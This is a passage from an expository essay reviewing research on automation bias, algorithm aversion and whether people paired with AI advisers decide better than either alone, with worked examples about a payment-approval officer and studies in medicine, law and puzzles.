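Knowing how AI works may protect people from over-relying on it in a different way than knowing the task does. Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants tried to identify aircraft in a military scenario, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answers. The researchers expected people with a little knowledge of AI to be the most likely to rely on it too much, because they would know enough to feel confident but not enough to recognise its limits.

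The results largely matched this prediction. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice, those with somewhat more relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those with the most. However, the researchers measured people's backgrounds rather than assigning them, so people who had sought out AI may have differed in other ways. A short introductory course might move staff from slight aversion to over-reliance, although the survey did not test that.

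Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets showed less automation bias and better-calibrated trust. Kahn and colleagues think military education and exposure to AI may explain the difference, but acknowledge they cannot prove it. Timing could also explain it, because the public answered at least two years earlier, when fewer people had used AI chatbots. So could self-selection, because the cadets had chosen a military career and volunteered for the survey.

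### Physicians and wrong advice from language models

Language models can give a fluent argument for a wrong diagnosis, which older alarms and markers could not. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial run in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate a model's output critically. They diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

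NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports on two groups of physicians, one offered sound recommendations and the other offered partly flawed ones. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. Graders who did not know which group a physician belonged to scored the diagnostic reasoning. The average score was 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The physicians' leading diagnosis was wrong in 9.5% of cases in the first group and 23.9% in the second. Only half of the second group's recommendations contained errors, so the effect on those cases was probably about twice as large as the averages suggest.

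The trial shows that physicians can still defer to wrong AI advice after 20 hours of training. It cannot show whether the training helped, because every participant had received it. It also had no group that worked without AI, so some of the gap between the groups reflects the benefit of correct advice rather than the harm of wrong advice. In a similar trial with 72 physicians and the newer ChatGPT-5.1, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, cues about the accuracy of the advice raised scores by 7.6 points, which suggests that physicians without the cues still accepted some of the planted errors.

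*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) used a model's natural mistakes instead of planted ones. Forty-six physicians in dermatology, from 21 countries, each answered 16 questions alone. After each answer, they saw the response of an AI that searches medical literature and cites its sources, and could then revise their own answer. The share of wrong answers fell from 29.2% to 17.4%.

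That average includes both over-reliance and under-reliance, which occurred at almost the same rate in the same physicians on the same day. In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong, and the physician gave up the right answer in 17 of these (35%). In another 171, the physician was wrong at first and the AI was right, and the physician did not adopt the correction in 61 of these (36%).

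The physicians also judged whether the AI's citations supported its answer. When that answer was wrong, they abandoned their own right answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought at least one citation supported the AI, but in only 2 of the 25 where they thought none did. Chanda and colleagues see apparent support from citations as a safety risk. The influence may also run the other way, because a physician who already finds the answer convincing may read its citations generously. Either way, many of these physicians looked at the AI's evidence and misjudged it, so saved effort does not fully explain their deference.

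Studies of pathologists, who examine tissue for signs of disease, report much lower figures. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a crossover trial in which the AI showed pathologists 5,264 predictions, 120 of them wrong. Pathologists worsened their diagnosis by adopting a wrong prediction in 12 cases, or 0.2% of all the predictions shown. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts estimated whether a measurement on a tissue sample was above or below 25%. They replaced a right judgment with the AI's wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%, and made the opposite change in 29.

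The 0.2% and 7% are shares of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right and so could not mislead anyone. The 35% for dermatologists is a share of the cases in which their initial answer was right. Dividing the lung pathologists' 12 errors by the AI's 120 wrong predictions gives a rate of 10%. This is still lower than the dermatologists' rate, perhaps because the pathologists were more confident or the AI's mistakes were easier to see. In a Milan study of mammography, radiologists followed deliberately wrong advice in about a third of cases, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*. Anyone comparing two products by their published rates of automation bias needs to know what each rate is a share of.

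### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, propose the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of reasoning for oneself. They distinguish it from offloading, in which someone gives a machine a specific task, such as a sum, but keeps thinking about the problem. Their three experiments used short puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

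Participants could consult a version of ChatGPT inside the survey. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the tempting wrong answer, with a short, confident explanation, on about half of the puzzles, chosen at random. The table shows the percentage of puzzles that participants got wrong.

| Experiment and condition | No AI available | AI gives the right answer | AI gives the wrong answer |
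|---|---|---|---|
| 1: laboratory, 359 people | 54.2 | 29.0 | 68.5 |
| 2: no time limit* | 53.1 | 20.0 | 79.6 |
| 2: 30 seconds per puzzle* | 67.4 | 28.7 | 87.9 |
| 3: no reward or feedback | 57.6 | 31.5 | 69.3 |
| 3: reward and feedback | 35.8 | 19.0 | 54.5 |

*In the second experiment, which had 485 participants, the two columns with AI cover only people who opened the chatbot at least twice. The third experiment had 450 participants.

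In every condition, people whose AI was wrong did worse than people who had no AI. In the first experiment, participants opened the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its right answers 93% of the time and its wrong answers 80% of the time. Access to the AI also raised their average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half of its answers were wrong.

The 80% figure overstates the AI's influence. Its wrong answers were the ones people tend to think of by themselves, and 54% of answers were wrong even without it. Someone who had already thought of "ten cents" before reading it would count as following the AI, even if the AI didn't change their answer. The increase in errors from 54% to 69% is a better measure of the harm.

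It is harder to decide whether the participants were biased or reasonably trusting. Shaw and Nave acknowledge that cognitive surrender "is not inherently irrational", since deferring to a better judge can be the best choice. Most people have good reason to expect a chatbot to solve a short puzzle, and nobody had told the participants that this one would often fail.

The third experiment partly addresses this objection. Some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and were told immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the control group. They also followed slightly more of its right answers, so they had become better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious. But they still accepted most of the wrong answers, even though they could have checked each one with a little arithmetic. For example,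 if the ball costs ten cents, the bat costs $1.10 and the total is $1.20, not $1.10. Reasonable trust probably doesn't explain all of their deference, although they had only seven puzzles in which to learn how unreliable the AI was.

The experiment introduced the reward and the feedback together, so it cannot show whether people had been saving effort or trusting the AI too much. Differences between individuals point towards trust. In the first experiment, people who scored one standard deviation higher on trust in AI had about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer, while those who scored one standard deviation higher on measured intelligence had odds about three-quarters lower. Trust also predicted following the AI in the second experiment, but intelligence did not.

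People with 30 seconds per puzzle followed wrong answers about as often as people with no time limit, 72% compared with 75%. But when they did reject a wrong answer, they were less likely to find the right one. Similarly, the experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* overturned right judgments at about the same rate under time pressure but made worse estimates. A hurried officer may also sense that the AI is wrong about a payment but not have time to work out the right answer.

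Capraro, Marcoccia and Quattrociocchi tried to rule out sensible delegation by asking people about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, which their AI usually got wrong. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports that 27% of answers were right without the AI and 9% with it. The share of people willing to admit that they did not know fell from 44% to 3%. Paying people for accuracy raised the share of right answers with the AI only to 16%, and the share of admissions of ignorance only to 8%.

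This design shows that deferring was a mistake, but it may not have been irrational. A participant who had found other chatbots reliable could reasonably have expected the same here, unless something revealed that the model was bad at films. The sharp drop in how often people said "I don't know" is more striking. People who would have said it now had an answer to give, and they seem to have treated having one as a sign that it was correct.

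### When people reject good advice

People also reject machine advice they should accept, which researchers call algorithm aversion. The consequences can be as serious as those of automation bias. Kahn and colleagues cite the American warship USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own wrong judgment instead. Horowitz and Kahn describe the opposite failure in 2003, when errors in the Patriot missile's automated identification system and a practice of defaulting to its automated settings contributed to two accidents that killed three people.

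In the best-known research on algorithm aversion, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in 2015 that people often stop using an algorithm after they see it make a mistake. Logg, Minson and Moore found in 2019 that people frequently preferred an algorithm's judgment to a person's in structured tasks, a tendency they called algorithm appreciation. The two findings are compatible, because a person may start with high expectations of a machine and lose faith in it when it visibly fails. Lowering one's estimate of an aid's accuracy after an error may be reasonable caution for someone who has seen only a few of its answers, but abandoning the aid after one error is unreasonable if it is still more accurate than the alternative.

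Some of what looks like automation bias may be ordinary advice-taking. In a 2026 experiment, Pearson, Dror and colleagues asked 295 people to say whether each of 80 faces was real or computer-generated (*Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*). Every face came with guidance attributed to either an AI or other people, and the guidance was right exactly half the time. Someone who ignored it would have agreed with it on 40 faces. On average, participants agreed with the AI on 48.4 faces and with the people on 46.9, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

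These averages imply that participants misjudged about 24% of faces when the guidance was right and 43% when it was wrong. An earlier group without guidance had misjudged about 29% of the same faces. Pearson and colleagues conclude that people used the guidance strategically, because they agreed with it more often when it was right. But a participant who could tell some of the real faces from the fake ones would have shown the same pattern without reading the guidance. The source of the advice did matter in one respect, because people in the AI group with more positive attitudes to AI were worse at telling real faces from fake ones. Trust in humans made no such difference in the other group.

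Several conditions help explain why some studies find deference and others find aversion. People are more likely to reject a machine's advice after seeing it make an error, and more likely to accept it after a run of successes. Horowitz and Kahn note that people also become more cautious about algorithms as the stakes rise. That may partly explain why Kentucky's judges so often departed from risk assessments, although they also had to answer publicly for a bad release.

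Deference also depends on whether the person asked for the advice. Shaw and Nave's participants who chose to open the chatbot followed its wrong answers most of the time. In an experiment by von Schenk and colleagues, when the lie detector flagged someone as lying, people were more likely to accept the result if they had paid for it. People who ask a machine for help are often already unsure of the answer. People with strong prior opinions defer less, and experts who hold such opinions can reject good advice as readily as bad.

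The form of the output also affects whether people defer. The mammography readers could dismiss a mark on the screen by examining the area beneath it, but when a mark was missing, they had no particular area to check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise concludes that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

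The finance officer could therefore make both kinds of error in the same week. After the AI wrongly flags three genuine payments, she may dismiss a correct warning about a fourth. She may then pay a forged invoice because no warning appeared. If the company records only how often she agrees with the AI, the two mistakes will partly cancel out, and she will appear to trust it about the right amount.

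## When a person and a machine together decide better than either alone

To learn whether the finance officer and the AI decide better together than either would alone, the company has to count her correct decisions separately for the requests the AI judged correctly and those it got wrong.

### Joint accuracy

Let p be the share of cases that the machine gets right. Let a be the share of those cases in which the person ends up right too, and w the share of the machine's wrong cases in which the person ends up right. The accuracy of the pair, T, is then

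T = p·a + (1 − p)·w

The machine alone has an accuracy of p, so the pair beats it only when T is greater than p. Subtracting p·a from both sides turns that condition into

(1 − p)·w > p·(1 − a)

The left side is the share of all cases in which the person corrects the machine's mistake. The right side is the share in which she replaces its correct answer with a wrong one. The pair is more accurate than the machine alone only if the left side is larger.

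Suppose the company reviews 1,000 doubtful payment requests and later learns which were genuine. The table shows how many the AI and the officer judged correctly in this invented example.

| | AI right (900 requests) | AI wrong (100 requests) | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 900 | 0 | 900 |
| Officer alone | 740 | 60 | 800 |
| Officer with the AI's advice | 873 | 20 | 893 |

With advice, a is 873/900, or 0.97, and w is 20/100, or 0.20, so T = 0.9 × 0.97 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.893. The advice helped the officer a great deal. She got 133 more requests right among those the AI had right, and 40 fewer among those it had wrong. But she corrected only 20 of the AI's wrong answers and replaced 27 of its right answers with wrong ones, so the company would have made seven fewer mistakes by following the AI every time. She would have matched the AI if she had corrected 27 of its 100 mistakes.

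Her agreement rate would not have shown any of this. She followed the AI on 953 requests and overruled it on 47. Depending on which 47 she chose, the pair could have been right on anywhere from 853 to 947 requests. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives a more extreme example, in which an AI is right two-thirds of the time and people follow it two-thirds of the time. The pair could then be right in every case or in only a third of them.

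Improving on a machine's decisions gets harder for a person as the machine becomes more accurate, because there are fewer mistakes to correct and more right answers to overrule by mistake. A person who wrongly overrules 3% of the machine's right answers cannot improve on a machine that is right more than about 97% of the time, even if she corrects every mistake.

### What the pair needs

Complementarity is possible only if the person and the machine make different mistakes. In the example, the officer and the AI were both wrong on 40 requests when each judged alone, and no method of choosing between their verdicts can get those right. At least one of them was right on the other 960, so the pair could get at most 960 right by always picking the better verdict.

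The AI and the officer disagreed on 220 requests. The AI was right on 160 of these and the officer on 60. Suppose the company uses the AI as a second reader and settles every disagreement by telephoning the supplier. Both readers are right on 740 other requests, so the company is more accurate than the AI alone if the calls give the right answer in more than 160 of the 220 cases, or 73%. The extra accuracy requires 220 telephone calls. Researchers have also combined independent judgments by formula instead of leaving the choice to the person. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) describes the gains from this as well documented.

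The officer is more likely to be right when the AI is wrong if she knows something it doesn't. She may have heard from a supplier last week that it was changing banks, or know that the chief executive is on a flight and cannot have sent an email. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) lists such one-sided information among the things a designer should check for before combining people and AI. If the officer sees only what the AI has read, and the AI weighs it better than she does, she will usually be wrong when she disagrees with the AI.

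She also has to tell which advice is wrong. In the example, she and the AI disagreed in 220 cases, of which the AI was right in 160 and she was right in 60. If she can't settle these disagreements with a telephone call, she beats the AI only if she is more than 2.7 times as likely to keep her own answer when the AI is wrong as when it is right. She kept her answer in 20 of the 60 cases in which she was right (33%) and 27 of the 160 in which she was wrong (17%), assuming that she never abandoned a right answer that the AI shared. She could therefore tell good advice from bad to some degree, but she did worse than the AI because she was only about twice as likely to keep her answer when the AI was wrong.

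### The meta-analyses

The pairs in published experiments have usually failed to meet these conditions. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, all of which measured the person alone, the machine alone and the two together. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples, so they could combine results from very different tasks.

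| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against the person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, tasks of choosing between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, tasks of creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, person stronger than machine | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, machine stronger than person | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

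On average, people did better with the machine than without it, but the pair did worse than the better of the two alone. The same is true of the officer in the invented example.

The gain on creative tasks comes from only 34 results and could be zero, though it differs significantly from the loss on decisions. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that even creative work includes routine parts that a machine can fill in, such as the standard paragraphs of a document. In most of the decision experiments, by contrast, the person and the machine each judged the whole case, and the person then chose. Approving a payment is this kind of decision.

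The difference is larger when the results are split by whether the person or the AI was better alone. The person made the final decision in over 95% of the systems, and Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are better at a task may also be better at judging when to take advice about it. They illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same interface for different tasks. The AI was right 73% of the time both in spotting fake hotel reviews and in classifying pictures of birds. On the reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and the pair 69%. On the birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and the pair 90%. By the formula, people must have been right on at least 63% of the birds that the AI got wrong, even if they never changed a right answer to a wrong one.

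These averages are a poor guide to any particular system, because the results varied widely. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall effect. Researchers also seem to have been readier to publish comparisons with the unaided person when they were favourable, so the 0.64 may be too high. Tests found no such bias in the comparison with whichever did better alone, the person or the machine.

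Most of the machines in that review predated chatbots. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) is an automated successor by the same researchers, in which AI agents find the studies, read them and extract the figures. It covers 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the first review. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35.

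The second figure comes from only 54 of the 451 experiments, because the rest did not measure the AI alone. Removing the outliers reduces the loss to 0.20. The agents may have made mistakes, and the human checks on them were small. An auditing AI from a different developer agreed with 83% of their decisions on whether to include a paper. Even so, two reviews of almost entirely different studies found the same pattern, so it is unlikely to be an accident of either. The pattern may not hold for the newest models, because the successor review includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear.

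Berger and colleagues accept the 2024 figures but dispute what can be concluded from them about people's potential. They re-examined the 74 papers behind the review and found that a typical experiment gave participants one session, about 30 cases, no practice and no information about which answers had been right. Those conditions give people little chance to learn when to trust a machine. In the ten papers where some participants did learn the outcomes, the pair did slightly better than the better of the two alone (a gain of 0.12). In the other papers it did worse (a loss of 0.17), though neither figure differs clearly from zero. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers, with a gain of 0.30 when participants learned the outcomes and a loss of 0.31 when they didn't.

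None of the 74 papers compared participants who learned the outcomes with otherwise identical participants who did not, so something else about those experiments may explain the difference. The gain with explanations is based on 24 results. It supports a reasonable hypothesis about how to train the finance officer, but the evidence is too uncertain to assume that training will make her better than the AI.

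### People who override a better tool

Participants in Green and Chen's experiments on risk scores lacked both private information and a way to recognise bad advice. In the first experiment, described earlier, people with the tool forecast defendants' risk better on average than people without it, but worse than the tool alone. The researchers scored each forecast as 1 minus the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so a perfect forecast earned 1. The average was 0.756 for people without the tool, 0.786 for people with it and 0.807 for the tool itself. Of the participants who had the tool, 24% beat it on their own set of defendants and 64% did worse.

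Green and Chen found that more confident participants were less accurate, and that participants' ratings of the tool were unrelated to how well it had done on the cases they saw. Among the 156 who described their method, the ten who simply followed the tool scored highest. But the experiment gave people little chance to add anything, because they saw only the five facts that the tool used, plus the defendant's race and sex. A judge in a courtroom may also hear that the defendant has just started a job or has nobody to drive him to court.

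In a second experiment, reported in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen varied how people received the tool's forecast. They recruited 1,156 people to judge defendants and 732 to judge loan applicants. Four of the five ways of providing the forecast made people reliably more accurate than having no tool. People were most accurate when they made their own forecast before seeing the tool's. But under all five, people failed to rely on the tool more when it was accurate than when it was not.

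Accuracy improved in every version except the one in which participants learned the real outcome after each case. This seems to contradict Berger and colleagues, who would expect outcomes to help. The kind of outcome may explain the discrepancy. If a tool puts a defendant's risk at 30% and he is then arrested, the forecast may still have been right, so a participant who counts it as an error learns the wrong lesson. Berger and colleagues warn that noisy or delayed feedback can obstruct learning. The finance officer would get clearer outcomes, since a request is either forged or genuine, but she might wait weeks for them.

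Another experiment tested the common hope that a person will at least catch a machine's worst mistakes. In Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop*, Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova describe asking 292 students at ETH Zurich, a technical university, to predict how well other people had done in a mathematics test. The students could take an estimate from a statistical model or from other people. The two estimates were almost identical, each off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average.

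When choosing the model meant using its estimates unchanged, 66% of the students chose it. Letting them adjust the estimates raised that share by 7 percentage points and made them more confident, but their adjustments made the final predictions less accurate. They were less likely to adjust estimates with large errors than those with small errors, and tended to change them less when they did. The students had only a short profile of each person, so they may have had no way to recognise a large error. The result still counts against relying on a person to catch a machine's serious errors without first testing whether she notices them.

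### Radiologists and other physicians

AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average in a 2023 experiment by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz, even though trained experts should have more to add than students or online volunteers. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), which reports this result and reanalyses the data, attributes part of the behaviour to automation neglect, in which people give the machine's prediction too little weight compared with their own information. The radiologists' failure was therefore closer to that of Kentucky's judges than to that of the mammography readers who missed unmarked cancers.

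A hospital study suggests that such reluctance can fade with use. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced an AI that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings at first, but only 12% by the second year. Some radiologists rejected half of these findings, and others accepted nearly all. Each radiologist's monthly workload nearly doubled, while reading speed and patient mortality did not change.

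That is good evidence that the AI fitted into the hospital's work without obvious harm, but weaker evidence about joint accuracy. The fall in rejections could mean that radiologists had learned which findings to trust, or that they had stopped checking. Agreement alone cannot distinguish a rise in a from a fall in w, and deaths are too rare and have too many other causes to reveal small changes in either.

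Trials of language models mostly compare physicians who have the model with physicians who don't. Their results range widely:

- *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports a radiology experiment in which a model's standard answer raised accuracy by 5.0 percentage points and a list of possible diagnoses raised it by 2.5. Both differences were small enough to be due to chance.
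- In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 orthopaedic physicians diagnosed 40 cases, then saw suggestions from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and diagnosed them again. Accuracy rose from 42% to 69% among mid-career physicians and from 59% to 83% among senior ones. Some of the gain may have come from seeing each case twice.
- *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial with 68 students. Those with a model named the correct leading diagnosis 77.5% of the time, against 32.4% for those without. On one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, nobody in the unaided group was right.

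The gains seem largest where people knew least, as we would expect if the model supplied most of the knowledge. But comparing aided people with unaided people doesn't show whether the model would have done even better alone.

Chanda and colleagues' trial of dermatology physicians, described earlier, allows that comparison. The published counts imply that the AI was right in 87.5% of the decisions, against 82.6% for the physicians after they had seen its answers. The physicians improved a great deal but still did worse than the AI, as the finance officer did in the invented example.

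Whether doctors or AI models diagnose more accurately can change quickly. *Quo Vadis, AI-Empowered Doctor?* cites a review of 83 studies in which older models made the right diagnosis 52.1% of the time and expert physicians did 15.8% better. A hospital that based its procedures on that finding would need to repeat the comparison with each new model.

In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), participants managed the stock of a simulated business with help from a conventional optimisation program. Those who also saw a language model's recommendation scored 0.534 on average, about 10% higher than the 0.484 scored by the better of the two alternatives, the person with the program or the model with the program. The gain is very unlikely to be due to chance among these participants, but they faced only three stock scenarios, too few to show that it would extend to other businesses.

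### Whether to remove the person

If the AI alone is right on 900 requests and the officer and the AI together are right on 893, the obvious remedy is to let the AI decide, and the officer could do other work. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* collects similar cases from baggage screening, face matching and medical imaging, where people using an AI did worse than the AI would have done alone. The article suggests that people override good advice because they underestimate the machine and want to feel useful, especially if they are responsible for the result.

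In-Mind nevertheless rejects removing people, partly because a company that does so can never do better than its machine. That is a reason to look for better ways of combining people and machines, but it does not justify keeping a reviewer who lowers accuracy today, unless she provides some benefit that the accuracy figure does not measure.

It doesn't account for some mistakes being worse than others. Suppose that the officer's 20 corrections were 5 forgeries the AI had passed and 15 genuine payments it had flagged, and that the 27 answers she spoiled were 2 forgeries and 25 genuine payments. Compared with the AI alone, she then prevents three more forged payments and refuses ten more genuine ones. Keeping her makes sense if a forged payment costs more than about three times as much as a refused genuine one, before counting her salary. A forged €84,000 transfer surely does. Vaccaro and colleagues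 make the same point about medicine and bail, where a person may be worth including if she reduces rare but very harmful errors.

The calculation can also go the other way. If she had corrected two forgeries and spoiled five, with the same totals, the company would pay three more forgeries and refuse four more genuine payments because of her. The company therefore has to find out which mistakes she corrects, because knowing that some are expensive doesn't settle the matter.

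Rare events are the hardest case because a test may contain none. If a new type of fraud appears once in 5,000 requests, a test on 1,000 requests has about an 82% chance of missing it entirely. The AI's measured accuracy would then not show how well it detects that fraud. An officer who knows the business might find the request odd, but she might also miss it, as Sele and Chugunova's students missed the largest errors. This gives a company good reason to doubt its test results, but it favours the officer only if she has information or methods that work on unfamiliar cases. Calling the chief executive is one such method, and a company could require the call without giving the officer the final decision.

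Some decisions have no correct answer to test against. A risk score can estimate how likely a defendant is to miss court, but someone still has to decide how much risk justifies jailing a person who hasn't been convicted. Green and Chen cite due process and the punitive assumptions built into risk scores as reasons not to leave the decision to the scores, even though the scores predicted more accurately than the participants in their study. In the payment office, someone might have to decide whether to pay a struggling supplier early. A prediction of whether the supplier will survive helps, but it doesn't determine how much the company owes a firm it has worked with for 20 years.

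Involving a person doesn't guarantee fairer decisions either. In Green and Chen's first experiment, when the tool's forecast was higher than people's own, it moved their forecasts about 26% more strongly for black defendants than for white ones. The participants were not judges, who might behave differently. But a company or court that keeps a person involved for the sake of fairness needs to check that the person makes the decisions fairer.

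Accountability is another reason to keep a person involved, since a customer who loses money needs someone who can explain the decision and put it right. That person doesn't have to approve every payment. The company could make a named manager answerable for letting the AI decide and for the limits on what it may do. Holding the officer responsible for each approval makes sense only if she can judge the AI's advice. If she can't, her signature mainly protects the people who chose the system. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* likewise warns against keeping a human "ceremonially" in the loop.

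The case for removing the person seems convincing for frequent, reversible decisions with a clear right answer, once the company has tested the machine on its own cases and weighed the different kinds of mistake. Where the person decides better than the machine, the 2024 review gives good reason to keep her and add the machine. Many jobs contain both kinds of decision, and a company can divide them accordingly. In the payment office, it might let the officer overrule the AI only when she can name a fact the AI did not have. If that rule kept 15 of her 20 corrections and prevented 20 of the 27 cases where she changed a correct answer to a wrong one, the pair would be right on 908 requests, more than the AI alone.

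It is uncertain whether such rules work as well in practice. The 2024 review found only three experiments that assigned separate parts of a task to people and machines in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 could easily have been due to chance. The 2026 successor also links a division of labour to better joint results, but presents the link as a hypothesis to test. Dividing the work also creates the problem that Bainbridge described, because the officer will lose skill at handling any requests that the AI settles alone.

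## Presenting advice so that the person still judges

In the invented example, the finance officer could somewhat tell the AI's good advice from its bad advice, but not well enough to beat the AI. The company might improve that ability by changing when she sees the advice, what the advice contains, and whether the AI questions her reasoning. Making her more suspicious isn't enough, because she would also reject more of the AI's right answers.

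### Advice before or after a first judgment

A person who reads the AI's advice first tends to start from it and look for reasons to agree. If she has to decide first, she examines the case herself and notices when the AI disagrees with her. Researchers use the term "cognitive forcing function" for any device that makes people think before they can accept an answer.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such devices. Their 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a substitute for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. In the ordinary designs, its suggestion and explanation appeared immediately. In the forcing designs, participants chose first and could then revise their choice, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see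 it. The table shows how often they found the right ingredient.

| Design | All meals | Meals the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Advice shown at once | 56% | 8% |
| Forcing designs | 57% | 27% |

Forcing cut the share of wrong suggestions that people followed from 64% to 48%. Overall accuracy hardly moved, so losses on the meals the AI got right must have offset most of the gain on the meals it got wrong. The averages imply that accuracy on the meals it got right fell from about 72% to 67%.

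The earlier formula for joint accuracy shows when such an exchange is worthwhile. If a new design raises w, the person's accuracy where the machine is wrong, by Δw, and lowers a, her accuracy where it is right, by Δa, the pair improves only if

(1 − p)·Δw > p·Δa

In the meal experiment, forcing raised accuracy by 19 points on the quarter of meals where the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 points on the rest, for a slight net gain. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, the same two changes would lower overall accuracy by 2 to 3 points. Forcing therefore becomes less attractive as the AI improves, unless the AI's rare mistakes are as expensive as a forged transfer.

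Participants also rated the forcing designs as more complex, and they handled wrong advice best with the designs they liked and trusted least. Over-reliance fell clearly only among people who enjoy mental effort, from 77% to 57%. Among the others it fell from 50% to 37%, a drop that could be due to chance.

The three forcing devices did not differ significantly, so this experiment does not favor committing first over the other two. But in Green and Chen's second experiment, people forecast most accurately when they made their own forecast before seeing the tool's. Other results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing devices did not reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused in judgments about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), about 400 people answered questions before seeing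 advice from GPT-4o. On logic questions from a law school admission test, those who saw ordinary advice still switched to the model's answer in 56% of cases where it was wrong and differed from their own.

Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke (2025), in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, suggest why committing first may achieve so little. The person and the machine still analyse the case separately, so the person has to make sense of a finished answer without having taken part in the reasoning behind it. The person is also anchored to their own prediction. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026), which proposes a procedure for accountants, treats the risk of anchoring as an open question. Its procedure hides the language model's panel until the accountant has recorded a conclusion, the main evidence for it, and a confidence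 level from 0 to 100%.

A company may want that record even if it does little to improve the final decision, because the AI cannot serve as a second reader without it.

### Verdicts, confidence scores and explanations

A bare verdict such as "genuine" is quick to read but gives the officer nothing to check, so she can only go by how much she trusts the AI in general. A confidence score could help her decide when to resist the verdict, provided the scores are calibrated, meaning that verdicts given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. An explanation ought to help more, since faulty reasoning should alert her to a wrong verdict.

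*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2020) tested explanations on beer reviews, book reviews and law school logic questions, with about 100 people for each version of the display. When judging whether a beer review was positive or negative, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI was right 84% of the time. People who saw the AI's verdict with a calibrated confidence score were right 89% of the time. When the display also highlighted the words that supported the verdict, accuracy was 88%. Explanations brought no significant gain on the other tasks either, even when a human expert had written them. No version showed the verdict without the score, so the experiment could not measure how much the score itself contributed.

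These averages combine two opposite effects. Explaining the verdict tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right, but on the beer reviews and logic questions it made them less accurate when the AI was wrong. One reason is that the explanation gives only the case for the verdict. Suppose a review opens with praise and ends with a complaint, and the AI wrongly calls it positive. The highlighting draws the reader to the praise, and she may never weigh the complaint. People can also take a fluent explanation as a sign of competence, whatever its content.

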